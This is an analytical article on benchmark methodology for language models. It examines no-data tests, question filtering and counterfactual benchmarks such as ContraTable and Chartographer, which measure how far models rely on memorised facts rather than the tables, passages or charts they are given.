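The right answer should be much more probable given the series and the question than given the question alone. The question "Who was the first US president?" fails this condition because no series makes its answer more probable. The condition sets no threshold for "much more", but if each question has four options, the score without the series should ideally be close to 25 percent.

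The researchers then used GPT-4 to build a benchmark. GPT-4 wrote about 8,700 scenarios in which something changes over time, each with a short program that generated a matching series. It also wrote 100,000 multiple-choice questions about what would happen to a series if the scenario changed. For example, one series gave customer counts at a café after it was featured on television, and one question was what would happen to the counts if the café stayed open all night.

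For the no-data test, the researchers removed the series from the prompt but left its metadata, such as the units and the start and end dates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these questions and for a second set, described below, in which each question compares two series.

| Model | One series: without data | One series: with data | Two series: without data | Two series: with data |
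|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 78.4 | 78.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 82.6 | 82.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.4 | 88.2 | 29.8 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 51.3 | 52.7 |

On the one-series questions, the models answered between 78 and 93 percent correctly without the series. Adding the series made almost no difference to the scores of three models and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score.

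The café question shows how. The wrong options are that customer counts would not change, that they would rise by day and fall by night, and that they would spike throughout the day. The right one is that the night hours, which used to show zero customers, would now show some, though fewer than at breakfast and lunch. Anyone who knows what a café is can pick that out. The wording also helps, because in all three café questions that Merrill and colleagues print, the option that is evidently right is the longest, even though their prompt told GPT-4 to keep the wrong answers similar in length.

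Merrill and colleagues attribute the high scores to parametric knowledge, which is fair if that includes general knowledge of cafés. No model could have memorised these series, because they did not exist until the researchers ran the programs, which drew their settings at random, so the scores must have come from plausible guessing. *TS-Agent* (Liu, Fons and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets the result too narrowly, as knowledge leakage and a sign that models rely on memorised knowledge.

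GPT-4 wrote the questions itself, but that can't be the main reason it did well, because LLaMA-7B, a small model from another company, scored 78 percent. The researchers also had two other models write about 1,000 questions each, and GPT-4 answered more than 97 percent of those correctly without seeing the series.

### Questions about two series

Merrill and colleagues tried reordering the options and changing what GPT-4 was given when it wrote the questions, but the models could still answer without the series. They then switched to questions about pairs of series. GPT-4 rewrote the program that generated a scenario's series to reflect a hypothetical change, the new program generated a second series, and GPT-4 wrote questions comparing the two. One question was whether both series started from the same level of pollution. The researchers then put every question to GPT-3.5 without either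 series and discarded those it got right, which removed almost half and left more than 130,000.

The repair worked for three of the four models, whose no-data scores fell to between 24 and 30 percent. GPT-4, however, still got 51.3 percent without the series and 52.7 percent with them. Data scientists who saw the series as plots got 67 percent, so there was useful information in the data that GPT-4 wasn't using. (They did not attempt the questions without the plots, so it's unclear how much of the 67 percent was also guesswork.)

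To find out what GPT-4 was relying on, the researchers edited 144 of the questions by hand. In each, they replaced one wrong option with a copy of the right answer that had a number changed. In the pollution question, the right answer was "yes", with a starting level of 1,000 units, and the other three options all began with "no". The researchers replaced one of those three with a second "yes" that gave a starting level of 500 units. GPT-4 scored 28.4 percent on the edited questions, both with and without the series. Humans scored 61.7 percent.

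This is roughly what would happen if GPT-4 had been choosing whichever option looked most like a right answer. It would have picked a convincing near-copy in about half the cases it previously got right, reducing its score from 51.3 to about 26. A model that read the starting values from the series could easily have distinguished 1,000 from 500. Merrill and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 recognised typical features of its own right answers, although they stress that this is a hypothesis.

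They also wrote 52 questions about real series that a model could have memorised, including US unemployment, US imports from China and Covid-19 cases in Massachusetts. GPT-4 answered 36.6 percent correctly, or about 19 questions, compared with the 13 expected from blind guessing. It scored about the same without the series, and the researchers point out that it may have memorised the figures. With so few questions, however, its score is hard to distinguish from guessing. The answer options were also not all valid, as the four dates offered for the peak in Covid cases include 31 September, which does not exist.

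Liu and colleagues later ran newer models on 4,000 of the synthetic questions. With the series supplied, GPT-4o got 79.8 percent on questions about one series and 43.1 percent on questions about two. These scores are difficult to interpret because Liu and colleagues did not repeat the no-data test, and LLaMA-7B had got almost as many of the one-series questions right with no series. Their comparison of GPT-4o-mini with their own system is more useful. On two-series questions, the model alone got 44.1 percent, while the system, which gives the same model tools for calculating statistics from the series, got 57.3 percent. The extra 13 points probably came at least partly from the data, although the system also checks its answers before giving them.

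### The test in later benchmarks

Four later papers ran no-data tests on quite different material:

- Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *QuAnTS*, ask about human movement, recorded as the positions of 24 joints over 16 seconds.
- Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, re-examine existing sets of questions about long passages of text, including 2WikiMQA and HotpotQA.
- Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, ask about United Nations reports in six languages.
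- Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, set long data analysis tasks based on public files and notebooks from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions.

| Questions | Model | Score from blind guessing | Without data | With data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAnTS, yes or no | Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 50% | 64.5% | 62.9% |
| QuAnTS, three options | Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 33% | 33.3% | 34.0% |
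| 2WikiMQA | GPT-4o | low | 35% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | low | 41% | 69% |
| MGAL, single paragraph | Average of 12 models | 25% | 31% | 73% |
| LongDS-Bench | GPT-5.4 | near 0 | 1.7% | 43.5% |
| LongDS-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | near 0 | 1.2% | 32.0% |

Divo and colleagues used a stricter test than the others. They first trained the model on the benchmark's training questions and answers, without the movement data, so it could learn any pattern linking a question's wording to its answer. For questions with three options, it evidently learned none. For yes-or-no questions it reached 64.5 percent, which the researchers describe as close to guessing. That seems to understate the result, because the test set contains thousands of these questions and a gap of 14 points can't be luck. Memorised recordings can't explain it either, because the movements are synthetic. Perhaps the answer to some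 kinds of question is more often "no".

To check that the questions could be answered, they also trained the same model with a written description of the movements in place of the joint positions. It got 99 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, so it had failed to improve with the joint positions because it couldn't read them. This check is a useful addition to a no-data test, since equal scores with and without the data can mean either that the questions don't need the data or that the model can't use it.

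Memorisation is a much better explanation for the results of Fang and colleagues. Their questions are about real people, places and works, and most require a specific name or date, which is hard to guess. Without seeing the passages, GPT-4o gave exactly the expected answer to 35 percent of the 2WikiMQA questions and 41 percent of the HotpotQA questions. The researchers conclude that its training text included parts of the datasets. The model may instead have learned the facts elsewhere and never seen the benchmark. The distinction matters when investigating how a benchmark leaked, but the score is an equally unreliable measure of reading in both cases.

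Fang and colleagues also use a broader definition of leakage, which is less convincing. A question counts as leaked if the model answers it without the passage, gets it wrong after a rewording, or gives the original answer to a version with a contradictory meaning. By this definition, they flagged and revised 81 percent of the 2WikiMQA questions and 71 percent of the HotpotQA questions. But a model can get a reworded question wrong for reasons unrelated to leakage, and some models scored higher after the rewording. Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 63 to 80 percent on 2WikiMQA.

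### Which questions survive in MGAL

MGAL is the closest of these benchmarks to official statistics because it uses public documents from an official body. Its no-data score is 31 percent, slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. After correcting for guessing, this is equivalent to knowing about 8 percent of the answers.

Li and colleagues give examples from that small remainder. Without the report, models could still give 2030 as the target year for malaria goals and the official designation of a well-known UN document. They failed on details that mattered only within a particular report. Asked when a strategic guidance initiative had started, they answered with the much better known 2030 Agenda instead of 2016. Asked how many obstacles a report described, they answered "many" instead of two.

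In the question about the guidance initiative, memory supplied a familiar but wrong date. The no-data score counts this the same as a wrong random guess. If the same thing happened with the report in the prompt, memory would be overriding the text, and a test that counts only right answers would not detect it.

These are a few examples rather than a classification of all the questions, and the 31 percent is an average over 12 models, one of which could have much better recall than the rest. Still, the pattern is what research on memorisation would predict, since the questions that remain answerable without the data concern widely repeated facts rather than obscure ones. Official statistics may be different, because leading models can recall unemployment and inflation even for unremarkable months. A question about such a month can therefore be answerable without the table when one about an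 equally obscure detail from a UN report would not be.

### Why LongDS-Bench scores so low

Each of the 68 tasks in LongDS-Bench is a chain of about 33 requests, in which later requests build on earlier ones. A task might define a group of customers, score them, revise the definition, and then go back to the first version. Many answers are lists of items with a number for each. Xu and colleagues took the general course of the analysis from public notebooks but added new steps, so that the notebooks' conclusions would not answer the questions. When they compared the wording of each task with its source notebook, only 2.3 percent of four-word sequences and 0.9 percent of 13-word sequences matched.

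With no data files, GPT-5.4 scored 1.7 percent, so it clearly could not recite the answers. But almost any model would score near zero on this test, even one that remembered the files well, because it would have to carry out the entire analysis on the rows it remembered. The test can't detect smaller benefits from memory. A model that has seen many notebooks about the same file may already know what the columns mean and which rows need cleaning, but this would help only once it had the file. It is unknown whether GPT-5.4 benefited in this way, and the 1.7 percent score is little evidence either way.

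### When the data trigger the memory

A more general weakness of a low no-data score is that questions written to accompany a table often don't make sense without it. "In which month did the rate rise most?" is clear under a table headed "US unemployment". On its own, it doesn't specify the country or the kind of rate, so even a model that had memorised every US unemployment figure could only guess. Once the table's heading identifies the series, the model can answer "April 2020" from memory, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had read the answer from the table.

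Some of MGAL's questions have this form. One asks what is demonstrated "across paragraphs 16, 18". Memorised UN text would not help a model answer it unless the model could identify the report. This question comes from a set that requires two paragraphs, and the no-data test used a different set.

None of these studies measured how often memory works in this way. An evaluator can reduce the problem by removing only the numbers and keeping the title, column headings and dates, as Merrill and colleagues did in part when they left the metadata in the prompt. Running a second version with the question alone would be better still. If the score is 30 percent with the question alone and 70 percent with the headings added, the headings are prompting recall or making guesses easier, which the question-only test would have missed. Neither version would detect recall prompted by neighbouring values.

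### Models that decline to answer

A model may also score badly on a no-data test because it declines to answer. When a prompt asks about a missing table, pointing out that the table is missing is arguably the best response.

Refusals probably explain a strange result in *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 503 four-option questions about long documents. Without the data, two of the five models tested got only 2 of the 33 questions about tables and other structured data right (6.1 percent), where guessing would give about 8. A model that guessed on every question would do this badly only about once in 200 attempts, but one that declined three-quarters of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 6 percent on average.

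Bai and colleagues don't explain the low scores, and they conclude that memorisation had little effect on these questions. A safer conclusion is that the test did not measure memorisation. Models certainly gave some invalid responses on the benchmark, because the paper also reports adjusted scores for the main results, which credit each invalid response with a quarter of a point, as if the model had guessed. The paper does not adjust the no-data scores in this way.

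The adjustment removes the penalty for refusing, but it still scores a refusal as if the model had no relevant knowledge. To measure that knowledge, the evaluator has to get the model to answer, for example by stating in the prompt that no data will follow and that it must choose an option anyway. Publishing the share of questions each model declined also helps. The Claude models declined far more often than the others on Kotawala's invented series, so comparing raw no-data scores could make them look less reliant on memory simply because they refuse more often.

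### Filtering out the answerable questions

Deleting the questions that models can answer in a no-data test, as Merrill and colleagues did, has several problems.

Filtering on a single run removes some questions that the model only guessed correctly. GPT-3.5 got almost half of the two-series questions right without the series. If it could work out a third of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, it would get half right (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2). The filter would then remove the third it could work out, as intended, but also another sixth it had guessed. GPT-3.5 would have to guess again on the remaining questions and would get about a quarter right. Its actual no-data score on the filtered set was 29.8 percent, which is fairly close to this estimate.

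The fix is to ask each question several times with the options in a different order, and to delete only those that the model gets right every time. A model guessing at random would get a four-option question right three times in a row only 1 time in 64. Repeating the questions takes more effort, but not much compared with writing new ones.

Stronger models are harder to guard against. A filter removes only the questions that one model can answer without the data at one time, and GPT-4 could still answer half of those that had passed the GPT-3.5 filter. Part of its advantage may have come from having written the questions. Even so, a benchmark that requires its data at release can become answerable without it a year later, as models get better at guessing and remember more. A no-data score is therefore valid only for the model that produced it, and evaluators need to repeat the test for each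 new model.

Deleting questions also changes what a benchmark covers. If Li and colleagues had dropped every question that models could answer without the report, they would have lost the question about the malaria target and kept the one about the number of obstacles, although the target is surely more important. For an unemployment table, the filter would delete the record rise in April 2020 and other turning points that people ask about. If the filter used a current model that recalls nearly the whole series, few simple questions would remain. The rest would be obscure questions or more complicated calculations, and a score on those may not indicate how well a model handles ordinary requests.

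Fang and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the passages instead of deleting the questions. They find the part of a passage that supports the answer and change it to support a different one. In their illustration, "Dubai" becomes "Mars". GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA fell from 69 to 45 percent on the revised passages, and they present the new score as a more trustworthy measure of reading. Some of the fall may well have occurred because the model could no longer answer from memory. But a passage that moves something from Earth to Mars is also strange to read, and other sentences may still point to the old answer. The evaluator can't tell from the two scores how much each of these contributed to the fall.

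## ContraTable, a test that changes the values in a table

*The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) introduces ContraTable, a benchmark that changes the values in a relational database (a set of tables linked by shared identifiers) instead of the text passages that Fang and colleagues altered. It asks matched questions about two copies of a football database, one with real facts and one with false ones. The correct answer is always based on the copy in the prompt. The main result is the accuracy gap, or how much lower a model scores on the altered copy than on the real one.

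The method comes from earlier work on conflicts between memory and text. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". For questions that a model had got right with the original passage, they counted how often it gave the old answer, the new answer or something else after the edit. Models trained on one set of questions gave the old answer up to 20 percent of the time, and models trained on another set did so up to 75 percent of the time. Models gave the old answer most often on questions they had seen in training.

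*DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of edit. Its ordinary model got 79 percent right on original passages and 67 percent on altered ones. A second model, trained on altered passages and on passages that did not contain the answer, got 85 percent right on the altered ones. The altered passages were therefore readable enough to answer from, although the second model may have learned to recognise edited text.

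### How the two copies differ

The data come from Transfermarkt, a website about football players and their transfers between clubs. They cover more than 37,000 players, 400 clubs and 80,000 games, and the questions concentrate on transfers from 2023 to 2025. Wang and Liu left the tables, columns, identifiers and links alone and changed three groups of facts:

- for countries, the capital, continent and football confederation
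- for clubs, the country, domestic competition and stadium
- for players, the citizenship, birth details, height and preferred foot

ContraTable shuffles the names within a column so that each moves to a different row and none appears twice. It changes fields that belong together, such as a country's name and its code, at the same time. It shifts dates and heights by small amounts and leaves records of transfers and match events unchanged. A link from a player to a country therefore still works, but it may lead to the wrong country, with the wrong capital.

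The test has 214 pairs of questions at three levels. The 61 lookup questions can be answered from one row of one table, such as the capital listed for a country. The 79 join questions require the model to match rows across tables, for instance to find the capital of a player's country of citizenship. The 74 questions about time also require it to work out which rows matter, usually from dates. GPT-5.5 drafted the wording, the researchers reviewed it, and a program calculated the right answers from each copy.

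Here is how a join question might work in the two copies, with made-up values.

| | Original copy | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Player's citizenship | France | Japan |
| Capital listed for France | Paris | Cairo |
| Capital listed for Japan | Tokyo | Lima |
| Right answer | Paris | Lima |

On the altered copy, memory can produce three different wrong answers. A model that ignores the tables answers "Paris". One that reads the player's new citizenship but recalls that country's capital from memory answers "Tokyo", and one that recalls that the player is French but reads France's capital from the table answers "Cairo".

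A question about time might ask whether, on a given date, the player's club was on the same continent as the player's country of citizenship. The model has to find the player's last transfer before that date, look up the club's country and continent, and compare that continent with the one for the player's country. The transfer is the same in both copies, but up to four of the other values may have changed.

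The prompt contains the rows needed for the answer and some randomly chosen rows. It instructs the model to use only the supplied tables and to give a short answer followed by a brief explanation, but doesn't mention that the facts might be false. GPT-4o then marks the answer and explanation together, using the right answer and the rows that support it.

### Results

The table gives the percentage of correct responses on the original copy, followed by the percentage on the altered copy.

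| Model | Lookup | Joins | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.7 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 72.2 | 59.5 → 44.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 91.8 → 86.9 | 74.7 → 43.0 | 45.9 → 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |
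| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3 → 65.6 | 63.3 → 34.2 | 43.2 → 35.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.8 → 57.4 | 30.4 → 16.5 | 29.7 → 28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45.9 → 34.4 | 10.1 → 7.6 | 28.4 → 23.0 |

A tenth model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without training to follow instructions, got only 5 percent right even on the original copy.

The better models can read a false fact out of a table. GPT-5.4-Mini got all 61 lookup questions right in both copies, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points on joins and 18.9 points on questions about time. Most of the smaller models lost far more on joins than on anything else. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, went from 62 correct answers on joins to 28.

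Larger models generally remember more facts, but within the Qwen and Gemma families the larger model had the smaller overall gap. The gap therefore depends at least as much on how well a model can work with the tables as on how much it has memorised, so it isn't a measure of memorisation.

Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge as reasoning gets harder. They also read the explanations that accompanied changed answers and found that in many cases the model had started to justify its answer with real-world facts. This is the study's most direct evidence, but they don't report the number of cases. The prompt also asked for the answer before the explanation, so the explanation may be a justification added afterwards rather than a record of how the model reached its answer.

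### Does the gap grow with difficulty?

Only one of the ten models, GPT-5.4-Mini, has a gap that grows from lookup to joins and again from joins to time. The gap is largest on joins for six models and on simple lookup for the three weakest.

Wang and Liu reasonably point out that a weak model has less room to fall on hard questions because it gets few of them right. But the pattern still doesn't hold when losses are measured as a share of each model's original correct answers. Qwen3.5-9B lost 23 percent on joins and 16 percent on time. Among the six models with the largest gap on joins, only Gemma-4-E4B lost a larger share on time.

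Guessing may make the gap at the hardest level look smaller than it is. The example about continents has a yes-or-no answer, so a model can get it right by luck in either copy. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct got 28 percent of the original questions about time right but only 10 percent of the joins, perhaps because the questions about time are easier to guess. Marking the explanation as well as the answer should catch some, but probably not all, lucky guesses.

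The samples are also small. There are 74 questions about time, so each is worth 1.35 percentage points. Gemini's drop from 94.6 to 89.2 percent is four questions, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4-Mini's drop is 14 questions, from 57 correct answers to 43. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 34 points for that drop, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The difference between this drop and the one on joins is no larger than its standard error. Comparing the pairs question by question could give more precise estimates.

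The increase in losses from lookup to joins is better supported, because it appears in seven of the nine models in the table. Combining tables seems to make altered values harder to use. The increase could also arise because join questions contain more altered values, each of which is another chance for error, but that would account for little of Qwen3.5-9B's loss. On lookup, this model had a net loss of only one of its 60 correct answers. At that rate, it would lose about 3 percent of its correct answers on joins if each question had two altered values, but it lost 23 percent.

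### Two ways that memory could produce the gap

Memorised knowledge could override the table. The model could follow the links to the right row but still answer "Paris" because it associates the player with France.

Memory could also be making up for poor reading, as it might have been in the earlier example with 100 questions. A model that fails to match the player to the right country can still recall "Paris", which is correct for the original table but not for the altered one. Its score is then lower on the altered tables because memory no longer helps, even though it reads them no worse than the originals.

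Either way, the original score overstates how well the model reads tables. But how well the altered score predicts performance on the bank's unpublished loan data depends on which explanation is right. If memory was making up for poor reading, the altered score is the better guide, because memory can't help with the bank's data either. If memory was overriding the table, the altered score is too low, because the bank's figures don't contradict anything the model has memorised.

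Wang and Liu plan to add a no-data test, which would help to separate memory from other causes. *TableSeek* (2026) ran one on its own table benchmark by sending only the questions, and scores were close to zero. ContraTable's results would probably be more mixed, since almost any model can name the capital of France but few will know a reserve player's height. If memory causes the gap, it should be concentrated in the questions that a model can answer without the table. A similar gap on the other questions would point to some other cause.

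They also plan to count stale answers, as the next benchmark, Chartographer, does for charts. A simple count would be too low for joins. In the example above, it would include "Paris" but miss "Tokyo" and "Cairo", although memory contributed to all three. The count would be too high for yes-or-no questions, because chance matches are even more common than with four options.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*, offer a way to avoid this problem. Each of their questions uses a table, a passage and a graph of linked facts, with one altered entity in each. They ask the model to list its steps, and they then compare the entities in that list with the intended ones. In the football example, a list that contained Japan followed by Tokyo would show where the model had departed from the table.

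### Altered facts may be harder to use

As with the altered unemployment table, some of the gap may arise because the new values look implausible or clash with the rest of the data. For example, ContraTable might move a famous Spanish club to Norway but keep its name and transfer history.

People find altered material harder too. When Longpre and colleagues checked samples of 80 to 100 passages by hand, the human reader found the intended answer in 91 percent of original passages and 82 percent of altered ones. In a sample of 40 model responses that matched neither the old answer nor the new one, almost half were names or phrases that did not appear in the passage. The researchers attribute such responses partly to implausible replacements.

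To separate the effect of implausibility from that of unfamiliarity, ContraTable would need a third copy whose facts are new to the model but don't contradict anything it has learned. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) includes a similar condition in its yes-or-no questions about causes. GPT-4o and GPT-5 got at least 90 percent right when the prompt repeated something they had already learned. With a new fact, such as rain causing a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables, they got between 60 and 75 percent. When the prompt contradicted what they had learned, for example by stating that heavy rain makes deserts expand, they did little better than chance. So a good part of the loss occurred even without a strong contradiction. These questions also required the models to use memorised knowledge, which ContraTable's do not, so the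 losses on ContraTable may differ in size.

However, swapping values could make memory errors more common than they would be with ordinary data. The values only change places, so "Paris" is still in the capital column, next to another country, and may be among the rows in the prompt. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, found that models were more likely to stick to a wrong remembered answer when it also appeared in the text. Overall, though, when real documents corrected a model's wrong answer, the model kept that answer in at most about 6 percent of cases. This is some reason to think that tests with false facts exaggerate how often models follow memory over the supplied text in everyday use.

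### The marker and the matching

GPT-4o, which marks the responses, also has memorised knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as markers after replacing the reference answer with a false one. On a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98 to 87 percent with plausible replacements and to 71 percent with random ones. Markers often rejected answers that matched their reference. If this happened in ContraTable, GPT-4o marked some correct answers on the altered copy as wrong.

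GPT-4o can't have rejected correct answers very often. It accepted all 61 altered lookup answers from two models, and Wang and Liu checked its decisions by hand and revised its instructions. Gemini's scores also set a rough limit on the error rate. On the altered copy, GPT-4o rejected 11 percent of Gemini's answers on both joins and time, so it can't have wrongly rejected more than that. An error rate of that size could account for GPT-5.4-Mini's whole drop on joins, but not for its drop on time. Using a program to check the short answers would remove most of the doubt.

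A smaller worry is that the program fills in the names and dates separately for each copy, so the two questions in a pair follow the same steps but may name different players. Some of the gap may then come from one player being easier to find than another.

### Having the model write a query

A model doesn't have to read the tables itself. It can write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and let the database software find the answer. For the capital of a player's country, the query might be:

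```sql
SELECT countries.capital
FROM players
JOIN countries ON players.citizenship = countries.name
WHERE players.name = 'the player in the question';
```

This query is correct for both copies. The software returns "Paris" from the original and "Lima" from the altered copy, because it only matches rows and has no memorised facts about the real world. It also performs the joins, where most of the models lost the most accuracy.

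The model can still use memorised knowledge when it writes the query. If it takes the player's French nationality from memory and queries only the capital of France, the software will return "Cairo". The model could also change the result when it writes its final reply.

Queries also introduce errors. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), the main failures are still in matching the words of a question to the right columns and values. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) found that models' answers changed when the same data came in a different but equivalent set of tables. In *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.24 on 145 questions when it wrote SQL and 0.55 when it wrote Python. Like SQL, Python code takes its values from the data, so evaluators can use either to keep memorised knowledge out of the answers.

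Wang and Liu plan to compare queries with direct answers on both copies. If most of the gap disappears when the model writes queries, the result won't show whether memory or implausible values caused the gap, since neither affects the software that runs the queries. The result would still be useful to the bank, which could avoid either problem by having the model write queries instead of reading the loan table.

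## Chartographer, a test that changes the data behind a chart

Chartographer does for charts roughly what ContraTable does for tables. It changes the data behind a published chart and repeats the question. It also counts stale answers, and it redraws every chart once with the original data to check whether redrawing alone changes the score.

Chartographer tests vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models receive only a chart image and a question, and reply with a brief explanation and an answer.

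### From one chart to eleven

Most published charts exist only as images, so the first step is to recover the numbers. GPT-5.2 extracts the data from the image and writes a Python program to plot them. Automatic checks compare the new chart with the original, and GPT-5.2 can revise its work up to five times. The researchers also reviewed the redrawn charts and rejected any that differed too much from the originals.

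GPT-5.2 then writes one program that generates new data in the same format and another that calculates the right answer for any version of the data. Each question gets one chart redrawn with the original data and ten variants whose new values may change rankings, shares or trends.

A made-up example is a chart of the US unemployment rate with the question "When did the rate peak?" The correct answer is April 2020 for both the published chart and a redrawing with the same data. In variants with changed data, the peak might be in June 2011 or February 2017. The title, axis labels and question would normally stay the same, so a model that relied on memory would still have the same cues for "April 2020".

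The 440 questions come from three existing benchmarks:

- ChartQA, a widely used set (150 questions about 75 charts)
- CharXiv, which uses charts from scientific papers (148 questions about 148 charts)
- ChartMuseum, which Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ChartMuseum*, collected from 184 websites, with questions written by hand (142 questions about 98 charts)

The researchers started with 335 charts and dropped 14, mostly because they had very dense data or unusual designs, such as energy-flow diagrams with many connected paths. They tested nine proprietary models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six smaller open models. GPT-4.1 mini marked the answers. Two other models re-marked the ChartMuseum answers, and any two of the three markers agreed about 98 percent of the time.

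### The loss on each benchmark

The researchers measured accuracy separately on the published charts, the unchanged redrawings and the variants. They also calculated the relative change between them, so a fall from 50 to 40 percent counts as a 20 percent loss. The table gives averages over all 15 models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on published charts | Accuracy on unchanged redrawings | Change on variants, relative to published charts | Change on variants, relative to redrawings |
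|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.2% | 88.4% | −4.3% | −4.5% |
| CharXiv | 49.6% | 54.0% | +1.1% | −6.1% |
| ChartMuseum | 45.0% | 44.9% | −18.2% | −17.1% |

The same pattern holds for the proprietary models alone. Their accuracy was slightly lower than on the published charts for ChartQA, no lower on average for CharXiv, and about a fifth lower for ChartMuseum. GPT-5.4, for instance, fell from 70.4 to 55.4 percent on ChartMuseum.

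ChartQA is probably easier because its charts often have the relevant numbers printed on them. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet copy out all the text on each chart without seeing the question, and then answer from that text alone. It got 74.1 percent right on ChartQA, compared with 87.4 percent when it could see the charts. On ChartMuseum it got 15.2 percent from the text and 61.3 percent from the charts. When the data in a ChartQA chart change, a model can often still read the new answer as text, while on ChartMuseum it more often has to judge the length of a bar or the course of a line.

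### What the unchanged redrawing rules out

Redrawing the same data can change a model's answer. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew each of their synthetic charts in eight styles. The three small open models they tested changed their answers across the styles on 59 to 73 percent of the questions. Plotting software had the largest effect. Such changes could be a serious problem for Chartographer, which draws all its variants with new code.

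Redrawing the charts does not explain the loss of accuracy on ChartMuseum, because average accuracy was almost the same on redrawings with unchanged data as on the published charts. This is also some evidence that the models weren't recognising the exact images. If they had been, accuracy should have fallen on the redrawings, unless the clearer drawing made up the difference. The models could still have recognised a chart from its title and labels.

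On CharXiv, the redrawings were easier to read than the published charts, perhaps because many of the original images have a low resolution. Changing the data lowered the models' scores, but the variants were also easier to read, so the loss would not be visible without the control.

The control can't show whether the new data are harder to read than the old. The researchers compared all the ChartMuseum redrawings with their originals and judged that 138 of the 142 questions were about as difficult as before. But this audit covered only redrawings that kept the original data, and a variant can be harder. On one published chart, a metals price index peaks in May 2024. In a variant, the peak moves to December 2024, which has no label on the axis. GPT-5.4 worked out the month, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered November, the nearest labelled month. This looks like a reading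 error on a harder chart, and memory is not needed to explain it.

Some variants are probably also easier. GPT-5.4 got 42 ChartMuseum questions wrong on the published charts, but it got about 36 percent of the variants of those questions right. The net loss is therefore smaller than the losses on other questions, because these gains offset part of them.

### Outcomes after a first success

The researchers also calculated accuracy on only the variants of questions that the model had answered correctly on the published charts. GPT-5.4 answered 100 of the 142 ChartMuseum questions correctly on those charts. Those 100 questions have 1,000 variants, and it answered 634 of them (63.4 percent) correctly.

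After answering correctly the first time, a model can answer a variant correctly, change its answer but get it wrong, or give a stale answer. The table gives the average percentage of each outcome for each group of models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of wrong answers that were stale.

| Benchmark and models | Right | New wrong answer | Stale | Stale share of wrong answers |
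|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 7% |
| ChartQA, open | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 16% |
| CharXiv, proprietary | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% | 22% |
| CharXiv, open | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% | 28% |
| ChartMuseum, proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% | 22% |
| ChartMuseum, open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% | 27% |

Proprietary models got 42.1 percent of answers wrong on ChartMuseum. Stale answers were 9.4 percent of all answers, or about 22 percent of the failures (9.4/42.1). On ChartQA, stale answers made up about 7 percent of these models' failures (0.5/7.1). Most failures on all three benchmarks were new wrong answers, which memory of the original answer can't directly explain.

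The stale rate may understate how often models repeat their first answers, because new data don't always change the right answer. For one CharXiv question, the right answer was the same on the published chart and on a variant, so a model that repeated its first answer there would count as correct. Calculating the stale rate only over variants with a new right answer would be more informative.

### Luck in the first score

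If a test keeps only the questions a model first got right, the model's score will fall on the new charts even if they are no harder. Suppose a model can read 40 of 100 charts reliably and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 60. It will get about 70 right, and about 70 again on a second set of equally difficult charts.

If we count only the 70 questions that the model got right the first time, it will answer the 40 reliable ones correctly again, but only about 15 of the 30 on which it was lucky. Its score is then 55 out of 70, or 79 percent. This selection leaves out the other 15 correct answers, which are on questions that the model missed the first time. The score appears to have fallen from 100 to 79 percent, although neither the model nor the difficulty of the charts has changed.

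The unchanged redrawings show how large this effect might be in Chartographer. The 15 models gave 959 correct answers on the published ChartMuseum charts. On the redrawings, 215 of those answers became wrong and 213 wrong answers became right. After a correct first answer, accuracy was 77.6 percent (744/959) with the same data and averaged 51.2 percent with new data. By this estimate, luck and redrawing account for about 22 points of the fall from 100 percent, and the new data for about 26. The proportions are similar on the other two benchmarks.

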